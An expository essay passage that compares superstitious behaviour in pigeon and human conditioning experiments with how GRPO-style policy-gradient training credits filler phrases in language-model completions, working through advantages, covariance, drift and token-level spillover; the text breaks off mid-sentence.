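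Staddon and Simmelhag's objection applies to habits that survive hundreds of meals. They accepted that one or two meals might produce a superstition that soon faded, because no animal can know after so few meals whether its behaviour mattered. A learner with only eight completions to go on is in the same position.

In *Reward and Punishment*, Staddon explained that a pigeon could find out whether its pecking produces food by pecking more slowly. Suppose it pecks once a second and the food has nothing to do with pecking. On average, the food will arrive half a second after the last peck, which feels much like cause and effect. If the bird pecks only once every ten seconds, the average gap grows to five seconds. If the food does depend on the peck, it will follow immediately at either speed. A bird that keeps pecking fast until every meal never makes this comparison, so its habit keeps it from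 finding out that the pecking is useless.

Experiments on whether pigeons can tell what they caused have had mixed results. In 1978 Peter Killeen trained pigeons to report, by choosing between two discs, whether their peck had turned off a light or the light had gone off by itself. They were right 80 to 90% of the time. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), repeated the test with six pigeons and also ran it with three seconds of darkness and three seconds of food. The birds again did well with the light, but they did worse after darkness and were close to guessing after food, even with extra training.

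This is awkward for Staddon and Simmelhag's account, because food is the event that a pigeon in a superstition experiment would have to judge correctly. However, the birds showed no general tendency to treat themselves as the cause. When they made errors, they tended to choose the right-hand disc, whichever answer it stood for. Gomes-Ng and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that pigeons become superstitious by mistaking themselves for the cause of the food. The pigeons may also have scored poorly because they had to turn away from the discs to eat, and by the time they turned back they may have forgotten what they did just before the food came.

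## Has later work settled why the pigeons behaved as they did?

In the 1980s William Timberlake and Gary Lucas, psychologists at Indiana University, tried to find out why two versions of the same experiment had given different results. Skinner's pigeons had each developed a ritual, and those of Staddon and Simmelhag had all ended up pecking the wall, but Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons did neither.

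### The pigeons that hugged the wall

Timberlake and Lucas reported nine experiments in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*. In most of them, the pigeons got free food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day. The chamber was roughly 80 centimetres square, so lack of room doesn't explain why a bird stayed beside the food hopper. Every three seconds, an observer noted what the bird was doing, and pairs of observers agreed more than 90% of the time.

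The four pigeons in the first experiment behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper. Then they returned to the hopper wall and stayed there until the next meal, stepping from side to side, bumping the wall with their breasts, scratching it with their feet, swinging their necks and bobbing their heads. None of them pecked the wall. This routine appeared within the first two sessions.

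Skinner had reported head-tossing, the pendulum swing and the sideways step as the rituals of different birds. In Timberlake and Lucas's experiment, they were parts of a routine that nearly every bird shared. Timberlake and Lucas suspected that Skinner had picked out whichever movement became more frequent in each bird, regardless of when it came between meals, and so had missed the shared routine. They did see individual styles, with some birds scratching or swinging their necks more than others.

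The lack of pecking was awkward for stimulus substitution, the idea that a pigeon treats a signal for food like the food itself. Timberlake and Lucas tried hard to produce it. Leaving the food out for only two seconds, as Staddon and Simmelhag had done, made no difference. A different breed, the White King, yielded one persistent pecker out of four. When they ran four of their usual birds for 50 sessions instead of 20, two eventually pecked in about a fifth of the observations. From the published studies, they concluded that pecking is frequent in no more than half of untrained birds, even in breeds inclined to peck. At that rate, a whole group of birds would seldom end up pecking, as Staddon and Simmelhag's did, so their result probably makes pecking look more universal than it is. (Two of their six birds had been in earlier experiments, which may have made them likelier to peck.)

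Timberlake and Lucas proposed that food delivered regularly triggers ways of getting food that a pigeon already has, and that the surroundings help determine which ones appear. Wild pigeons eat seeds that lie in patches. A bird that has just eaten usually moves off and keeps searching nearby, which would explain the circling. Timberlake and Lucas tested the idea by moving the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of four birds walked around it with their heads towards the ground, as pigeons do when they forage. The other two still spent much of their time stepping and bobbing at a wall, although no food had ever come from it.

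The wall behaviour is the weak point of the account, because Timberlake and Lucas could not say what it is for. They noticed that young pigeons begging for food also step, bump, bob their heads and raise their wings slightly, but they left the question open. Comparisons between species give the general idea some support. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study in which ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, had similar routines when given free food, while chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor. Skinner could have accepted a difference between species, since accidents can strengthen only what an animal already does. His account has more difficulty explaining why members of the same species behave so much alike.

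### Can free food keep a trained habit alive?

If accidental pairings build habits, training a bird to perform one act beforehand should make that act the habit. Timberlake and Lucas spent three days rewarding two pigeons for turning in circles and two for pecking the wall. They then delivered food regardless of what the birds did, and the observer didn't know which bird had learned which act. At first the birds performed the trained act often, so food must have followed it often. Yet turning and pecking both declined rapidly, and the wall routine replaced them. The training had only a slight lasting effect, which was that the birds trained to turn moved about more and were more inclined to stand still to one side of the hopper.

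Timberlake and Lucas also repeated the most persuasive part of Skinner's report, in which a bird stopped hopping when the food stopped and began walking instead when the food returned. They withheld food from four birds for 12 sessions, until the birds stood almost motionless. When free food resumed, all four went back to the wall routine.

In another experiment, they fed birds for staying close to the hopper for three seconds. If the wall behaviour had been sustained by food occasionally following it by chance, reliably feeding the birds for it should have made it much more common. With the rate of feeding held constant, the time birds spent at the wall did not change consistently. Only one bird already spent so much time there that it had little room to increase.

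Eldridge, Pear and colleagues found in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* (1988) that training had more lasting effects. They noted that Timberlake and Lucas had not measured how their birds behaved under free food before the training, which made any leftover habit hard to detect. So they gave three pigeons free food every 15 seconds for 10 to 13 sessions, while cameras tracked each bird's head 30 times a second. All three developed the wall routine.

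Then the pigeons had to earn their food by raising their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, towards the back of the chamber. None had done this before training. When Eldridge and colleagues made the food free again, the birds at first alternated between the old wall routine and the new movement. Eventually they combined the two, heading towards the sphere after a meal and returning to the feeder wall several seconds before the next one. Two birds did this consistently until the phase ended, after 20 and 33 sessions. The third did it less reliably, and had almost stopped by session 18 before the habit partly recovered.

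With up to 60 meals a session, the birds had kept making the trained movement for more than a thousand meals after it was no longer required. The free food seems to have helped maintain it, because when Eldridge and colleagues stopped the food altogether, both parts of the sequence died out within three to seven sessions. But the movement persisted early in the interval, when the next meal was furthest away, and the wall routine replaced it just before food arrived. This is the opposite of what we would expect if food mainly strengthened the act it immediately followed.

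Eldridge and colleagues suggested that a chain had formed by accident, in which going to the back of the chamber led to the wall behaviour, which led to food. They also noted that the wall behaviour had some use, because a bird beside the feeder gets to the food sooner and can eat more before it disappears. The birds may instead have learned where food could be earned, and regular meals kept them searching there. Both explanations fit the finding that the habit persisted with food and faded without it. The experiment had only three birds and no comparison group, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

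Skinner kept the original explanation. In the later book *Upon Further Reflection*, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner wrote that the effect of an "accidentally contingent" reward "offers some of the best evidence of the power of operant conditioning", and that this was possibly why Staddon and Simmelhag, among others, had challenged it. If food really could produce a ritual that had no effect on the food, that would be impressive evidence for reinforcement. But Skinner's guess about the critics' motives doesn't explain why their birds behaved so similarly.

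### Pecks that cost the pigeon its food

In 1969 D. R. Williams and H. Williams found a habit that persisted without even accidental reward. They lit a disc shortly before each meal was due and withheld the food if the pigeon pecked the disc, a procedure called omission training. The pigeons pecked anyway. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one bird in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available food. A computer model designed to reproduce the other birds' behaviour lost almost half of its 50 possible meals in each session.

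The chance of food was 0 after a peck and 1 without one, so the contingency (ΔP) was −1, the lowest possible value. Pecking and food also had no contiguity, because a peck always cancelled the food. The light's pairing with food probably kept the birds pecking. Whenever a pigeon did not peck, food followed the light, which made the light a better signal for food and the bird more likely to peck it next time.

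The pigeons were somewhat sensitive to the effect of pecking, but not enough to stop when a peck cancelled their food. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams used a disc that could be red or white. Pecking the red disc cancelled the food, while pecking the white disc made no difference. They matched the frequency of food with white to what the bird had obtained with red, so the only systematic difference between the colours was the effect of pecking.

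These birds may have been making two kinds of peck. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that whether pecks brought food affected how often the pigeons made long pecks, but not how often they made very short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and that food stimulates them directly. *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) compared food with electric shock. One colour of disc signalled food and another shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was due. The pigeons pecked at the signal for food, which lost them the food, and left the signal for shock alone, so they got the shock. It is hard to see how any rule that strengthens useful acts could produce this pattern.

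Timberlake and Lucas used omission training on the wall routine, withholding food if a bird stayed near the hopper. All four birds developed the routine at first. One kept it up despite losing food. Another soon began standing off to one side, and the other two gradually shifted to circling and to bobbing towards the middle of the chamber. Timberlake and Lucas had already seen these alternatives in other birds. Withholding food therefore had some effect, but it seemed to move the birds from one behaviour already in their repertoire to another.

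### Weakening the connection but keeping the pairings

In omission training, a behaviour reduces the animal's chance of reward. Another test keeps rewarding the behaviour as before but adds rewards at other times, so that the behaviour no longer makes any difference. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a 1980 experiment of this kind, in which L. J. Hammond set the chance of reward separately for when a rat pressed a lever and when it did not. Suppose a press in any given second has a 5% chance of bringing water, and water never comes otherwise. The experimenter then adds a 5% chance of water in every second without a press. A rat that keeps pressing at the same rate gets water after just as many presses as before, but ΔP has dropped from 0.05 to 0. Rats press less under these conditions, so pairings alone are not enough to maintain the behaviour.

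Contiguity could still explain the decline in pressing. The added water also arrives just after the rat has sniffed or groomed itself. If closeness to reward strengthens these acts too, they will take up time the rat used to spend pressing. So the decline shows that free rewards matter, but not that the rat compared two probabilities.

The same doubt applies to the experiments with signals and shocks. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, reported that rats' fear of a tone followed the contingency, as if they had calculated ΔP. But in 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that gives much the same result without any such calculation:

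$$\Delta V = k(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $V$ is how strongly the tone predicts shock, and $\Delta V$ is the change in $V$ after each period with the tone. $V_{\text{total}}$ is the combined prediction from everything present, including the cage. The number $\lambda$ is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and $k$ sets the speed of learning. The rule also applies to the cage, which is always present.

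Suppose shocks come in 40% of periods, with or without the tone. In the periods without the tone, the prediction from the cage settles at 0.4. Shocks are no more common when the tone sounds, so the tone adds nothing to the prediction and its strength settles at zero. If shocks come in 40% of the periods with the tone and never without it, the cage ends up at zero and the tone at 0.4. The rule responds only to events that occur together, one period at a time, yet the strength of the tone ends up equal to ΔP. An animal that learns only from the unexpected part of a reward or shock can therefore be sensitive to contingency without calculating it.

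### Asking the pigeon

Killeen's 1978 experiment is the most direct test of whether pigeons can tell what they have caused. His birds reported whether their own peck had turned off a light, and they were usually right. Gomes-Ng and colleagues write that the birds also leaned towards whichever answer earned more food, and that they were more likely to answer "I did it" when the light went off soon after a peck, so closeness in time served as evidence of cause.

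The second finding suggests that a pigeon could behave superstitiously even if it judges causes accurately. Suppose the bird estimates a 20% chance that its peck caused the event. If a correct "I did it" earns more than four times as much food as a correct "I didn't", the bird will get more food on average by always claiming responsibility. Similarly, pecking takes little effort, but a hungry bird that fails to peck when a peck is needed misses a meal. Killeen concluded that superstitious behaviour comes from such biases and not from an inability to detect causes. According to ASU News' *'Very superstitious'*, Killeen has since pointed to insufficient data and prior beliefs as possible reasons for the behaviour.

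When Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment, their pigeons were also better at recognising that the light had gone off by itself if at least half a second had passed since their last peck. The delay made much less difference when the event was food. In 1984 Killeen and a colleague found that pigeons judged less accurately after food than after a brief light, and that their accuracy fell with longer meals.

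Pigeons also behave differently when they earn food by pecking than when they get it free. In 1962 Appel and Hiss alternated the two arrangements within a session. Their pigeons pecked at a high, steady rate when food depended on pecking, and at a low, declining rate when it didn't. People can also judge how much their actions affect an outcome. In a 1985 study that Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite, students tapped a key and rated how much their tapping caused a result. Their ratings roughly matched the true probability that a tap would produce it.

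### The case for contiguity

A reward that reliably comes ten seconds after an act generally works less well than an immediate one, so dependence isn't all that matters. People are also less inclined to believe they caused something when it comes after a delay. But delay doesn't eliminate the effect of a real connection. In 1981 Catania and Keller inserted delays between pecks and the food they produced, and their pigeons still pecked faster than when food came regardless of pecking.

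Some experiments suggest that accidental pairings with food can maintain a behavior after a few deliberate rewards. In 1970 Allen Neuringer gave pigeons food for their first three pecks at a lit disc and then delivered it regardless of what they did, and the birds went on pecking. However, light paired with food can induce pecking by itself, so accidental pairings may not explain the result. When other experimenters repeated the procedure in 1989, the birds again kept pecking, but the free food rarely if ever came immediately after a peck. If accidental pairings were responsible, they must have worked even when food did not immediately follow a peck.

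Human experiments offer a closer parallel to an unnecessary phrase in a correct answer. In 1963 Catania and Cutts gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward at irregular intervals averaging about 30 seconds, while pressing the other never earned anything. Most people pressed both. A press on the useless button was often followed shortly by a rewarded press on the other, much as the pigeon that pecked the panel before the disc still got its food. When Catania and Cutts prevented any reward until some time after a person switched buttons, the useless pressing stopped.

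This is among the best evidence for contiguity, because a small change in timing eliminated the habit. However, the rule also changed the contingency. Before, an occasional press on the useless button had almost no downside, but now each switch delayed the next reward. People may have stopped because the pressing no longer came close to reward, or because it now delayed reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also object that the rule change may have affected the pressing in ways unrelated to reinforcement.

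Rituals under completely free rewards are less common in people. Koichi Ono gave 20 students three levers to pull and delivered rewards every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, regardless of what they did. Only three developed consistent superstitions. In a more recent experiment by Rey and colleagues, three of nine students temporarily made a useless response more often under free rewards, but this did not happen again when the experimenters repeated the conditions with the same students.

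Aeschleman and colleagues told some people to make the word "good" appear on a screen and others to keep the word "bad" from appearing, although nothing the participants did affected either word. Those most confident that they had control were trying to prevent "bad" when it appeared only every six minutes or not at all. They had been told to look for a method, and almost any method would have seemed to work because "bad" appeared so rarely. Their confidence may come more from inferring that their method worked than from any direct strengthening of their behavior.

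Therapists have also used free rewards on a large scale to treat problems such as self-injury, giving attention, food or breaks at set times, whatever the person is doing. If accidental reinforcement were powerful, this should often strengthen the harmful behaviour or create new rituals. Ingvarsson and Fernandez found that the treatment generally reduces problem behaviour and that accidental strengthening seems rare. They knew of no applied study in which the treatment had produced superstitious habits, although most of these studies recorded only a few kinds of behaviour.

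### Do rewards spill over onto their neighbours?

In the 1930s Edward Thorndike, who had studied the escaping cats, thought he had direct evidence that reward strengthens whatever is nearby. People heard a long list of words and answered each with a number from 1 to 10. Thorndike called some answers "right" and the others "wrong" by a plan fixed in advance. When people went through the list again, they tended to repeat the "right" answers. They also repeated "wrong" answers more often when these were next to a "right" one than when they were further away. Thorndike called this the spread of effect. If it were real, it would be a human precedent for a training method that rewards every token in a text along with the one that mattered.

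In the 1940s William Jenkins and Fred Sheffield offered a simpler explanation based on guessing habits. People asked for a series of numbers do not choose each one independently. Suppose someone never says the same number twice in a row but otherwise picks at random. If they answer 7 to a particular word on both runs through the list, their next answers on the two runs come from the same nine numbers and have a 1 in 9 chance of matching (11.1%). If they answer 7 on the first run and 4 on the second, only eight numbers are possible both times, and the chance falls to 8 in 81 (9.9%).

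Reward makes people repeat the "right" answer, and the guessing habit then makes the answer that followed it more likely to recur, although the reward has not strengthened that answer. Real guessing habits are stronger and more varied than this one, so they can produce a larger effect. Jenkins and Sheffield found that "wrong" answers after a "right" one recurred mainly when people had also repeated the "right" one, as their explanation predicts. The explanation works less well for answers that came before the rewarded one, because people give those answers before they repeat the rewarded one.

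A language model also generates each token based on the previous ones. If training makes one phrase more common, the words that usually follow it will become more common too, whether or not the reward strengthened them directly.

### What is still in dispute

Steele, Timberlake and Lucas, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez all reject Skinner's account of how a pigeon given free food settles on one act. For Steele, the decisive evidence is the head-in-magazine habit, which disappeared despite being paired with food hundreds of times. Skinner's explanation still has supporters elsewhere. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, for example, uses it to argue that the experience of free will might itself be a superstition.

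The critics disagree about what should replace Skinner's explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag treated most of the pecking as a response to a signal for food. Timberlake and Lucas thought even the pecks looked more like searching than eating, since many were glancing blows or sideways sweeps of the beak. They also disputed Staddon and Simmelhag's suggestion that the early activities serve needs other than food. Pigeons that receive water at regular intervals stay near the water source instead of circling away, which makes sense if circling is a search for scattered seeds.

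Ingvarsson and Fernandez favour a broader theory by William Baum, in which food and other events that mattered in a species' evolution bring out related behaviour, as do signals that have accompanied them. The behaviour may be inborn or something the animal once had to do for food, so the theory covers both the wall routine and the trained movement that survived in Eldridge and colleagues' birds. The risk is that if food can bring out almost any behaviour, innate or learned, the theory can explain most results after they are known. It is more convincing when it predicts the behaviour in advance, as Timberlake and Lucas partly managed with the hopper in the floor.

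Jin and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2022, that animals apply what they learned when their behaviour did produce food. Many laboratory pigeons have earned food by pecking, so they might reasonably try it again. But if they generally assumed that they were the cause, Gomes-Ng and colleagues' experienced birds should have leaned towards judging themselves the cause, and they didn't.

Accidental reward could still play a smaller part by sustaining behaviour that something else started, or by shaping its details. Timberlake and Lucas accepted that they could not rule this out. They argued that if accidents gradually reshaped an inborn routine, birds should begin alike and become more different over time. They had the impression that their own birds did the opposite, varying most at the start and then settling into the common pattern, but they had not measured this. They also did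 not test whether a bird that scratched more than the others had done so from the beginning, or had happened to be scratching when its early meals arrived.

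## Does crediting every token strengthen tokens that did nothing?

We can calculate how a reward affects a phrase that didn't contribute to it, because developers write a language model's learning rule, whereas psychologists have to infer a pigeon's from its behaviour.

Crediting every token doesn't always strengthen filler, because correct answers that don't contain a phrase such as "Let's unpack this" make it less likely. Researchers often treat strengthening as the obvious result. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write that if a completion succeeds because of one correct step, every token in it, including "irrelevant preamble and filler", is "reinforced equally". *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise objects that "mere fillers" get the same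 credit as the mathematics. On this view, the phrase becomes more likely with every correct answer that contains it, much as Skinner thought a head-toss became more likely with every meal.

### From a score to a change in the model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. Call them all $\theta$, and let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt $x$ with the completion $y$. If that completion earns a reward $R(y)$, the average reward is

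$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

Training should change the parameters in the direction that raises this average fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient and write $\nabla J$. The sum runs over every possible completion, far too many to list. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way around this. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is itself an average over completions that the model writes:

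$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The second step works because the probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So a trainer can estimate the policy gradient by sampling some completions, finding the change that would make each token more likely, and multiplying that change by the reward for the whole text.

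The reward for the whole text multiplies every token's term because of how the gradient is derived, and the derivation doesn't assume that every token helped. *ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) similarly argues that GRPO's equal credit for every token is a choice about how to estimate the gradient and "does not establish that every token contributes equally to the outcome".

At any point in a text, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if some rise, others must fall. As a result, $\nabla \log \pi$ averages exactly zero over the tokens the model might draw. A trainer can therefore subtract any fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the average gradient. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

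GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of completions for one prompt and uses the group's average reward $\bar r$ as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Every token in completion $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. If four of eight completions are correct, each correct one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. The advantages in a group add up to zero. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

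### What happens to an idle phrase on average

Suppose a completion contains the pet phrase with probability $p$, independently of everything else in it. The natural quantity to follow is the log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when the phrase appears half the time and about 1.4 when it appears 80% of the time. To make a completion with the phrase more likely, the policy gradient pushes the log-odds up by $1-p$. To make a completion without it more likely, it pushes the log-odds down by $p$. Multiplying by the reward and averaging gives

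$$p(1-p)\,P(\text{reward} \mid \text{phrase}) - (1-p)\,p\,P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no phrase}) = p(1-p)\,\Delta P$$

The expected push on a habit is $p(1-p)$ times its contingency. This product is the covariance of the habit and the reward. If the habit makes no difference to the reward, the expected push is zero.

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented solutions, 800 contain the phrase and 200 don't, and 90% of each group are correct. Each of the 720 correct solutions with the phrase raises its log-odds by 0.2, for a total increase of 144. Each of the 180 correct solutions without it lowers the log-odds by 0.8, for a total decrease of 144. Solutions without the phrase are a quarter as common, but each has four times the effect, so the totals cancel without a baseline or any contribution from the wrong answers.

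The pushes still cancel when the model uses the idle phrase more on some prompts than on others. When it used the phrase mostly on easy problems, the phrase had an overall ΔP of 0.33. The push depends on the model's probability of using the phrase on that particular problem, which was 0.8 for the easy ones and 0.2 for the hard ones. The pushes therefore cancel within each kind of problem, and the misleading 0.33 doesn't enter the gradient.

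The same argument applies within a text. Given the earlier text, each token is drawn at random, like the random assignment of patients in a medical trial, so nothing else can influence both the draw and the later success of the answer. Suppose the model tends to write the phrase after checking its arithmetic. Across all completions, the phrase would be correlated with correct answers. But among texts that are identical up to that point, with the check already done, those that continue with the phrase succeed no more often than the rest, so the expected push on that choice is zero. In this idealised case, the policy gradient distinguishes tokens that cause success from tokens that only accompany it, without anyone labelling the useful ones.

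The expected push on a habit is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a habit that appears half the time but only about 0.01 for one that appears 99% of the time. If a phrase lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, the expected push against it is 0.025 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. Training may therefore leave a nearly universal habit in place even though it does harm, because the model so rarely produces the alternative, so persistence alone is not evidence that reward maintains a habit.

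Tokens with equal credit therefore don't change equally. A correct answer with an advantage of +1 raises the log-odds by 0.7 for a token that had a 30% chance, but by only 0.01 for a token that had a 99% chance. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) cites findings that this kind of training tends to update a sparse subset of tokens, and that unlikely tokens can dominate the updates. Much filler is highly predictable once it has begun, so the probabilities of most of its tokens barely change.

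### Eight completions and luck

An average of zero does not mean that nothing happens in a particular batch. Take again the eight completions of one problem, four correct and four with an idle phrase, which can fall among them in 70 equally likely ways. The push on its log-odds, averaged over the eight, depends on how many of the correct answers contain it:

| Correct answers with the phrase | Wrong answers with the phrase | Arrangements | Push on the phrase |
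| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | −0.50 |

Chance alone therefore strengthens the useless phrase in 17 of the 70 arrangements, as we would expect from Skinner's account, and weakens it in another 17.

Trainers usually average over many prompts before changing the model. With 128 groups like this one, the accidental push typically shrinks to about 0.016 in either direction. A phrase that raised the chance of success by five percentage points would get an average push of 0.025, which is not much larger but has the same sign every time. Over 100 such batches, even this weak effect would add up to 2.5, while the accidental pushes, which partly cancel, would typically add up to 0.16.

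Luck can still decide the fate of an idle habit if training goes on long enough with few samples. Suppose that in each round a developer collects 50 correct completions and resets the phrase's probability to its share of those 50. The new probability $p'$ is on average the same as the old one, but it varies from sample to sample, with variance $p(1-p)/50$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = p(1-p)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50}\right)$$

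On average, $p(1-p)$ shrinks by 2% a round, halving in about 34 rounds. It can approach zero only if the phrase comes to appear in every completion or in none. Since the average probability never changes, a phrase that starts at 80% has an 80% chance of ending up in every completion and a 20% chance of disappearing. A phrase that starts at 2% has about a 36% chance of being absent from the first 50 completions, and after that it can't come back.

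Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift, a standard model of how a mixed colony of mice could turn white by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that the same mathematics describes a simple model that repeatedly learns word frequencies from its own output. Real networks don't copy their training data perfectly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) measured how far they depart from pure drift and found that they drift with an added bias, so a real phrase's frequency might change randomly while also tending in one direction. GRPO also changes probabilities much more slowly than the toy model does, because it adjusts them slightly instead of resetting them.

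So a single run can strengthen a phrase by accident. But a phrase that does nothing and appears half the time is as likely to become less common as more common, and a second run from the same starting point may have the opposite result. If a phrase becomes more common in nearly every run, chance is unlikely to be the reason.

### What the baseline does

A baseline doesn't change the average push, but it can reduce the random variation around it. Suppose a model answers 90% of problems correctly. Without a baseline, every correct answer strengthens everything in it by the full reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct answer counts for only 0.1 and a wrong one for −0.9. This makes the variance of the push on an idle phrase ten times smaller, and its typical size about three times smaller.

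In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues showed that the level of the baseline can affect which behaviour a learner settles on. If the baseline is lower than any reward, every update makes the learner more likely to repeat what it just did, good or bad. They called this committal behaviour. In one experiment, a learner chose between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, with a baseline of −1. Depending on the size of the learning steps, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on the worthless option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites early evidence that baselines may matter more for preventing such commitment than for reducing variance.

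This is the closest parallel to Skinner's pigeons in the theory of these algorithms. However, those runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps when the learner chooses an unlikely option. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary policy gradient does reach the better option in this two-option problem.

GRPO's baseline also prevents accidental habits from forming under Skinner's original procedure, in which every pigeon got food whatever it did. If every completion earned the same reward whatever it said, all the advantages would be zero and GRPO would not change the model. A model can pick up an accidental habit from GRPO only when some completions in a group score higher than others.

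### Following individual tokens

In these calculations, the phrase has its own log-odds, which nothing else affects. In a real network, the same parameters help to produce every token, so changing the probability of one token also changes the probabilities of others. Two recent papers examined how this affects credit assignment.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, considered completions that begin with the same words. Suppose six of eight completions open with "Let's unpack this", three of them correct and three wrong, and one of the other two is correct. GRPO gives the opening a credit of +1 three times and −1 three times. Since the opening tokens and everything before them are identical, these updates cancel exactly. Assuming that the trainer uses each batch for one update and weights all tokens equally, Sullivan and Koller proved that a shared opening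 gets the credit it would get if its reward were the average over all the completions that share it. An opening that appears in a correct answer can therefore become less likely if most of the other answers that begin the same way are wrong. In their training runs on mathematics problems, completions often shared openings.

Completions usually diverge after a few words but still share many tokens. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, compared the probability of every token in a batch before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half the tokens moved against their answer's advantage, becoming less likely in correct answers or more likely in wrong ones, which Cheng and colleagues call token flipping. The proportions of rising and falling tokens were very similar in correct and wrong answers, so the advantage did not by itself determine whether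 a token became more or less likely.

They explained it by breaking down the change in a token's log-probability. If $g_j$ is the gradient for token $j$, $\eta$ the size of the learning step and $N$ the number of tokens in the batch, then for a small step

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\Big)$$

The first term is the token's own push, which always has the same sign as its advantage. The second is the spillover from every other token in the batch, weighted by how closely the two tokens' gradients align. Cheng and colleagues, using the network's last layer as an approximation, found that the spillover is large mainly between two occurrences of the same token when the model was unsure of both. If each occurrence had a 30% chance, the factor reflecting this uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If each had a 99% chance,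 it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

To test this, they left selected tokens out of an update and checked whether that made a target token less likely. Leaving out randomly chosen tokens did so 50% of the time, as expected by chance. Leaving out other occurrences of the same token that the model had also been unsure of did so 75% of the time. Dropping one of those two conditions reduced the figure to 66%, and dropping the other reduced it to 43%. Because they changed the update and observed the result, this is good evidence that the spillover is real.

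If a word is about as common in correct answers as in wrong ones, its positive and negative pushes should largely cancel. Cheng and colleagues call this the cancellation hypothesis. For any feature $u$ that completion $i$ has to the degree $m_{i,u}$, the push that survives is

$$S_u = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(m_{i,u} - \bar m_u)$$

where $\bar m_u$ is the group average. This is the covariance again, now for a group of $G$ completions. For a phrase that appears in three of four correct answers and one of four wrong ones, $S_u$ is 2, and dividing by eight gives the +0.25 in the table.

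Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the tokens that became more likely were useful. For a sample of tokens, they had the model finish the text 256 times from just after the token and 256 times from just before it, and compared the success rates. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely had a better effect on the success rate, on average, than those it had made less likely, whether they came from correct or wrong answers. The difference grew with more prompts per batch and more completions per prompt, as it should if pushes from different completions cancel each other out. But it was small, on a scale of thousandths in the tests that varied the batch, so any one update only weakly separates useful tokens from useless ones.

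### Why did training on successes favour templates?

One result from Cheng and colleagues seems to contradict the calculation for an idle phrase. When they updated the model using only the correct answers in a batch, formatting and template words gained most. When they used the whole batch, the gains shifted towards nouns, verbs and connecting words that express the reasoning. This makes it look as if rewarding successes strengthens filler and only the failures counteract this, whereas in the example with 1,000 solutions the push on the idle phrase was zero even though the wrong answers contributed nothing.

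This result probably comes from where Cheng and colleagues measured the change, which was on the same batch of tokens they had just trained on. Each token in a correct answer contributes an update that raises its own probability. If one correct answer opens with "Let's unpack this" and another with "First, note that", the update makes each opening more likely in its own context, and both count as gains. These gains don't show that the model will use either phrase more often on new problems. A large network can adjust to individual passages to some extent, so the probabilities may rise in all of them while the model's general habits stay the same. Template words would also account for a large share of the total gain because there are so many of them.

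Some template words may contribute to reward. A checking program may require the answer in a certain format, and phrases that set out the steps may help the model calculate. Testing whether the words contribute would require applying the successes-only update and then counting them in completions of fresh prompts. If they had no effect on reward, their frequency should not rise on average over many batches, although it should vary more than under full GRPO.

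### Where the balance breaks down

Common training practices can disturb the balance. Trainers often split a large batch into several mini-batches and update the model after each one. A problem's correct and wrong answers may then land in different updates, so their pushes no longer meet. Cheng and colleagues separated them completely, putting all the correct answers in some mini-batches and all the wrong ones in others, and the model's performance fell substantially. When they instead kept all the answers to a problem together and balanced correct with wrong ones, average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose:

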